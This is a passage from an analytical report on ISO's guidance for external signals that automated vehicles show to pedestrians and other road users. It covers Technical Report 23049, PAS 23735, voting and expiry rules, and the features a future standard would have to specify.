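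If the message does vary, it should depend on where the car is driven, not where it comes from. A German car in China should display signals that Chinese pedestrians know, just as its driver obeys Chinese road signs. Residents, who see the signals every day, would then have one code to learn, and visitors would have to adjust.

The advantage of using a lamp with no earlier meaning will not last, and some places have already lost it. The "go" light on Japanese traffic signals is a bluish green that people there call blue, so a turquoise lamp may look more like permission to cross in Tokyo than in Berlin. Regulators could test this in a few days. China has a different problem, because people there have spent years beside cars whose small blue lights meant that a human was still responsible for the driving.

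## What ISO has produced and what it has not

In 2018 ISO concluded that there seemed to be no signal that most people in every culture would understand on first seeing it. People would need several encounters to learn any new signal, so ISO wanted few signals, and the same ones on every make of vehicle. It has since published a much longer document, but it has not chosen a signal.

### The working group

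ISO's work on external signals belongs to the ergonomics subcommittee (SC 39) of its technical committee for road vehicles (TC 22). ISO lists four working groups under SC 39, covering controls and displays, symbols, hand reach and seating measurements, and human vehicle interaction. External signals fall to the last of these, Working Group 8, but no group deals only with them. DIN, the German standards body, describes the group's remit in *ISO/TC 22/SC 39/WG 8 Human vehicle interaction* as the human factors of vehicle information and interactions in general.

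SC 39's official scope is "driver interaction with driver environment and driver systems", and most of its publications concern the driver, including documents on gear selectors, keyless ignition and dashboard symbols. According to Akamatsu and Kitazaki's *International Standardization for Human Factor Issues in Automated Driving Systems* (2018), Working Group 8 has discussed automated driving since 2014. One of its early reports covered people's state and performance when control passes between a driver and a system. Another covered external signals, which made pedestrians a new subject for a group used to studying drivers.

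Twenty national bodies participate in SC 39 and 16 more observe. If all 20 participants vote, a PAS needs 11 votes in favour, so ten against are enough to stop it. An International Standard needs 14 in favour, and six against are enough to stop it if no other countries vote. A standard signal would therefore need broader agreement than the guidance did.

The subcommittee also works with three outside organisations: the carmakers' association OICA, the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe. None of these is an organisation for pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people, though national bodies can include such people in their own delegations. SC 39's chair until the end of 2026 is Josh Domeyer of Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center, which favours signalling through vehicle movement over adding hardware. ISO expects chairs to be neutral,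 and national bodies cast the votes, so his position need not have affected the outcome.

### The 2018 report

ISO/TR 23049, the seven-page Technical Report of September 2018, leaves open whether automated vehicles need external visual signals. Its main recommendation is that, if vehicles do have signals, the whole industry should standardise them. ISO warned that different makers might introduce different signals, which could confuse people and make them less willing to trust the vehicles.

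ISO went through the messages that a vehicle could send and commented on each:

| Message | Example | ISO's view in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | A display of the car's speed | Benefits and drawbacks need more study |
| Driving mode | "The automated system is driving" | Disputed: it makes the vehicle more noticeable, but people might take advantage |
| Perception | Telling the car behind that someone is crossing ahead | Effectiveness unclear |
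| Acknowledgement | Showing that the vehicle has recognised a cyclist | Hard to direct at one person |
| Belief | "This pedestrian is not going to cross, so I will not stop" | Possible, with no recommendation |
| Instruction | Showing a pedestrian that it is safe to cross | Not recommended for now |
| Intent | "I intend to yield" | The message that people can interpret most consistently |

ISO argued against displaying instructions to pedestrians, drawing on experience with human drivers. Campaigns in Israel and Sweden had urged drivers not to wave pedestrians across the road, after several accidents in which a driver waved schoolchildren on without realising that cars were speeding through the next lane. A car that displays WALK could cause the same kind of accident. Instructions would also break with existing practice, since vehicle lamps show what the vehicle is doing, not what other people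 should do. The two-lane experiment by Ye and colleagues, published eight years later, supports ISO's caution.

ISO's preference for intent had weaker support. One argument was that an automated system plans its actions, so it can announce them more reliably than a human driver can. That is true of planned actions, but the system can still fail to see someone. The other support came from two Swedish studies of LED strips on cars, which shared an author, Victor Malmsten Lundgren. In the first, people interpreted the car's intentions confidently after a short one-to-one training session. In the second, they understood three patterns, meaning "I am driving in automated mode", "I am about to yield" and "I am about to start driving". The first of these is a mode signal, so the study does not show that intent is easier to convey than mode. The form of the message also matters, since intent icons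 did poorly in the test by Weiß and colleagues.

ISO mostly set sound aside. American rules were about to require quiet electric vehicles to make a noise at low speed so that blind pedestrians could hear them, and ISO thought any other sound would conflict with that noise. A blind person can tell from the noise that a vehicle is there, but not whether it is giving way. ISO therefore recommended visual signals, which leave blind people with less information than everyone else.

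A later passage weakens the recommendation on standardising. ISO wrote that makers should at least agree on the kinds of messages they send, even if "the specific implementation might slightly differ". If all makers signal "I am yielding" but each uses its own light pattern, pedestrians would know what kind of message to expect but would still have several codes to learn. The fallback becomes less useful as the implementations differ more, and ISO set no limit on the differences.

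The report's call for a common signal, the clearest ISO has made, carries even less weight because this type of document may no longer contain recommendations.

### Six years to the next document

Work on the second document, ISO/PAS 23735, began on 22 February 2019. The final text was ready for approval on 13 September 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/DPAS 23735*, a catalogue entry, and ISO published it on 24 March 2025. That is just over six years for a type of document that ISO offers for urgent market needs. Makers and regulators were busy in the meantime:

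| Date | At ISO | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Technical Report published | Research on eHMIs begins to grow quickly |
| 2019 | Work on the PAS begins | SAE publishes J3134 on marker lamps |
| 2020 | | Waymo introduces roof displays that help riders find their car |
| 2021 | Report on test methods, ISO/TR 23720, registered | China drafts a rule reserving marker lamps for level 3 and above |
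| 2023 | | Waymo's displays address pedestrians and cyclists; Mercedes-Benz wins approval for turquoise lamps |
| March 2025 | PAS published | |
| October 2026 | | The UN working party, China and the United States all have marker lamp drafts under discussion |

The PAS drew on work from several countries. Toyota's centre lists three of its papers as references in the PAS, and Japan's Cabinet Office includes the PAS among the standards its national research programme contributed to.

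ISO says the PAS is meant "to support future standardization". It also says that research suggests external displays will help other road users "in certain circumstances", and that the need for them is still under discussion. ISO expects automated vehicles to need channels for communicating with people, but makes these channels optional.

### What is in the 58 pages

ISO sells the PAS for 204 Swiss francs. The free sample ends at the start of clause 7.3, on signalling through movement, so anyone who has not bought the document can see only the headings of the later clauses. The page numbers beside those headings still show how much space ISO gave each clause.

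Its guidance on designing a signal takes up four pages, with short sub-clauses on how quickly people can learn a signal, whether it can address one person, its style of presentation, and its position, viewing angle, colour and brightness. The advice on evaluating a finished design and the clause on cultural and regional differences each take up less than a page. An annex of everyday traffic situations fills 23 pages and describes the message, the vehicle's movement and the means of communication for each situation.

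The annex may prove to be the most useful part for a future standard, because a committee has to know which situations need a signal before it can design one. The earlier clauses provide a way to sort those situations, by asking who or what decides which road user goes first:

- Under supervised control, a traffic light decides.
- Under partially supervised control, a fixed rule gives someone priority, as at a zebra crossing, but nothing enforces it at that moment.
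- Under unsupervised control with priority, the law says who goes first, but nothing on the road helps the vehicle resolve the conflict. ISO's example is a person crossing where crossing is not permitted.
- Under unsupervised control without priority, nobody has the right of way, as when two lanes merge.

ISO would prefer supervised control for all such conflicts but accepts that traffic lights cannot be everywhere. It describes partially supervised crossings as ambiguous, since the driver may not know whether the pedestrian will cross and the pedestrian may not know whether the car will stop. By this reasoning, a yielding signal is most useful at crossings without lights. A city could also reduce the need for such signals by installing traffic lights, which people already understand.

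In a passage on the history of shared roads, ISO expects that automated vehicles will probably need one system for communicating with pedestrians and cyclists and another for conventional vehicles. It presents this as a likely development, not a recommendation. Two systems would double what people have to learn, because most drivers are also pedestrians. The experiment by Colley and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that two are needed, since a single light band lowered mental demand for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers.

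ISO's history of vehicle lamps also shows the risk of settling on the wrong design. A 1952 study found that the mechanical arms then used as turn signals in Europe produced shorter reaction times at night, but flashing lamps replaced them.

### Vehicles outside the scope

The PAS covers only ADS-dedicated vehicles, so it leaves out level 3 cars and any level 4 car that its owner can also drive. A mode signal is most informative on these cars, because either a person or the system may be driving. On a vehicle that always drives itself, a mode lamp would never change, and a painted sign would give people the same information.

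ISO's assumption that people will recognise these vehicles by their design may fit lorries even less well than it fits Waymo's converted cars. The PAS covers heavy trucks and buses, and a driverless lorry could keep an ordinary cab, at least while makers adapt existing models. Other drivers on a motorway at night would see the usual lamps and outline.

The UN, Chinese and American drafts set rules for a lamp that shows the mode. Because of its scope, ISO's guidance concentrates on vehicles for which intent matters more than mode. Nobody is writing binding rules for an intent signal, although makers such as Waymo already use them.

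### Two designs that both follow the guidance

Because ISO's published advice does not prescribe a signal, two makers could follow it faithfully and still use the same signal for opposite meanings. Both might signal what the vehicle will do without giving instructions, keep the number of signals small, make them visible from several directions and make sure that they do not interfere with turn signals. One could then choose a white strip that pulses when the car is stopping, while the other uses a white strip that pulses when the car is about to move off and stays steady when it is stopping.

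Two makers can each do what ISO asks and still use different signals, so a pedestrian who learned the first maker's code could misread the second's and step out in front of its vehicle. The only safeguard against this is the 2018 recommendation that makers agree among themselves, which no maker can carry out alone.

The guidance still has some use. A maker that followed it would probably avoid displaying WALK and would consider blind spots, children and older people, all of which the PAS covers. If every maker followed it, their signals would at least be more alike than the 70 concepts that Dey and colleagues catalogued in 2020.

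### The label and the expiry date

Neither the PAS nor the Technical Report is an International Standard, although ISO's catalogue entries for both carry the words "International Standard published" next to the code 60.60. The code marks the stage a document has reached, and ISO uses the same wording for every type of document. The type appears in the reference, where "PAS" or "TR" follows "ISO/". A reader who takes the label literally might think that ISO settled the question in 2018.

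A PAS is also temporary. Under the Directives in force when ISO published this one, a PAS lasts three years, and the committee can then extend it once for up to three more. ISO must therefore decide by March 2028 whether to extend it, and by March 2031 at the latest it must convert the PAS into another type of document or withdraw it. These rules could change. According to JSA, the Japanese Standards Association, ISO's management board was reviewing all its document types in 2024 to better meet urgent needs.

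If a successor took as long as the PAS did, work begun now, in December 2026, would finish in early 2033, nearly two years after the PAS expires. On a 36-month schedule, the longest of ISO's usual ones, work would have to begin by March 2028 to finish before the PAS expires. The shorter schedule is realistic because the committee would have the PAS text to start from, but only if national bodies agree on what to prescribe. If they do not, and ISO withdraws the PAS, its only remaining document on the subject will be the seven-page Technical Report of 2018, which does not expire.

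There is little sign that work on a successor to the PAS has started. In 2025 Toyota's centre described the PAS as completing the standardisation effort and pointed to a journal issue as the place for the next phase of research. ISO counts five SC 39 projects in development. The list of work in progress in *AUE/12*, from the British standards body BSI, includes head-up displays, software updates and remote support for automated vehicles, but no new project on external signals.

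### The missing test method

ISO planned a companion document, ISO/TR 23720, on how to evaluate the behaviour of other road users when automated vehicles signal to them. Tran and colleagues record it as an approved work item, registered in 2021. In June 2026 it was not among the publications on iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/TC 22/SC 39*. BSI still lists the project at the proposal stage, but that is weak evidence that it is still active, since the same list shows as unfinished two projects that ISO has already published. BSI's page for the project, *PD ISO/TR 23720 Road Vehicles*, does not describe what the report would cover.

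The Dutch research organisation TNO (2021) found few standards or evaluation criteria for external signals. Text size was the exception, but research suggested that ISO's standard for electronic displays might require much larger letters than a car needs. A shared test procedure would let a committee compare different makers' signals without first choosing between them. It would also reduce the inconsistency that kept Tran and colleagues from pooling results.

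SC 39 has already written such procedures for drivers. ISO 17488, from 2016, standardises the detection-response task. A driver presses a button whenever a small light or vibration appears, and slower or missed responses show that another task, such as using a voice-controlled menu, is taking up attention. Another of its standards covers how to measure the visual demand of a screen in a moving car. Nothing comparable exists for pedestrians. Researchers could adapt the detection-response task for someone waiting at a kerb, to measure directly the effort that a shared code is supposed to save.

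Among ISO's other documents, the closest to external signals is ISO/PAS 8235, published in 2024. It sorts vehicle systems into five types according to how far they adapt, from those that don't adapt at all to those that respond to what they infer about the user and the situation. According to iTeh Standards, it can also apply to devices that communicate with pedestrians. It would help a regulator describe a display that changes depending on who is looking, but it gives no guidance on whether to allow one.

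### Robots on the pavement

A separate series, ISO 4448, covers delivery robots, which meet pedestrians at closer range than cars do. Tran and colleagues list it as a draft series dating from 2022. Its first part, a 24-page overview of what ISO calls public-area mobile robots, appeared in 2024. ISO is therefore actively working on machines in public spaces, but the series belongs to a different field, intelligent transport systems.

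The signals on robots already in service vary as much as those on cars. Tran and colleagues describe some robots that use lights, flags and operating sounds, and others with eyes, emojis and displays meant to express emotion. Someone who learns that a pulsing strip on a car means "I am stopping" could soon meet a robot on which it means something else. SC 39 and ISO's committee for intelligent transport systems can see each other's documents, so they could prevent such a clash with little effort by agreeing that a pattern with a meaning on the road keeps that meaning on the pavement.

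### Too slow, or rightly cautious

Critics can point out that ISO itself warned in 2018 that makers might each introduce their own signals, and wrote that consistency was "paramount" if the industry added any. Makers then introduced their own signals, while ISO spent six years on a document that does not prevent this. By the time a successor could appear, some people will have been reading Waymo's signals for most of a decade.

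In ISO's defence, it had very little research to go on. Tran and colleagues found that research on eHMIs was negligible before 2017 and ran at roughly 90 to 100 publications a year from 2019 to 2024, so ISO's 2018 report came at the very start. Much of what followed undermined the obvious choices. Researchers liked cyan, for example, but a cyan ISO signal for yielding would now clash with the marker lamps. UN lamp rules would also have kept an ISO signal off ordinary production cars in many countries.

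The defence is convincing for colour, brightness and the choice between light and text, where the evidence remains thin. It does not cover a rule that one pattern may have only one meaning, or a rule about which event switches a signal on, because both need agreement more than research. Caution is also a poor explanation for the unfinished report on test methods, because a committee waiting for better evidence has good reason to standardise how people collect it.

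The table compares ISO's record with the features that a standard for a common signal would have to specify. ISO prescribes none of them. "Advises" means that the 2018 report gives guidance on the feature or that the PAS has a heading for it. "Silent" means that the report gives no guidance on the feature and the PAS has no heading for it, although a later clause of the PAS could still mention it.

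| Feature | ISO's position | What prescribing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a vehicle must signal | Advises: optional | Evidence of a benefit in real traffic |
| Message | Advises: intent favoured, mode disputed | A list of the situations that need a signal |
| Viewpoint | Advises: describe the vehicle, give no instructions | Mainly agreement |
| Light, text or symbol | Advises | Comparisons outdoors and at a distance |
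| Sound | Advises against adding sounds | Tests with blind pedestrians |
| Colour | Advises | A choice that avoids the marker lamp's colour, and tests of the exact shade |
| Light pattern and its meaning | Silent | Mainly agreement |
| Position and viewing angle | Advises | Sight-line tests for each type of vehicle |
| Brightness | Advises | Measurements by day, at night and in rain |
| Coordination with movement | Advises | Tests of signals that come on before braking |
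| Event that switches the signal on or off | Silent | Mainly agreement, once those tests are done |
| Addressing one person | Advises | Proof that a display can be aimed reliably |
| Fit with existing lamps | Advises | Agreement with lamp regulators |
| Differences between countries | Advises | Tests in more than a few countries |
| Extra signals that makers add | Silent | Mainly agreement |
| Test method | Advises briefly; separate report unpublished | Finishing ISO/TR 23720 |
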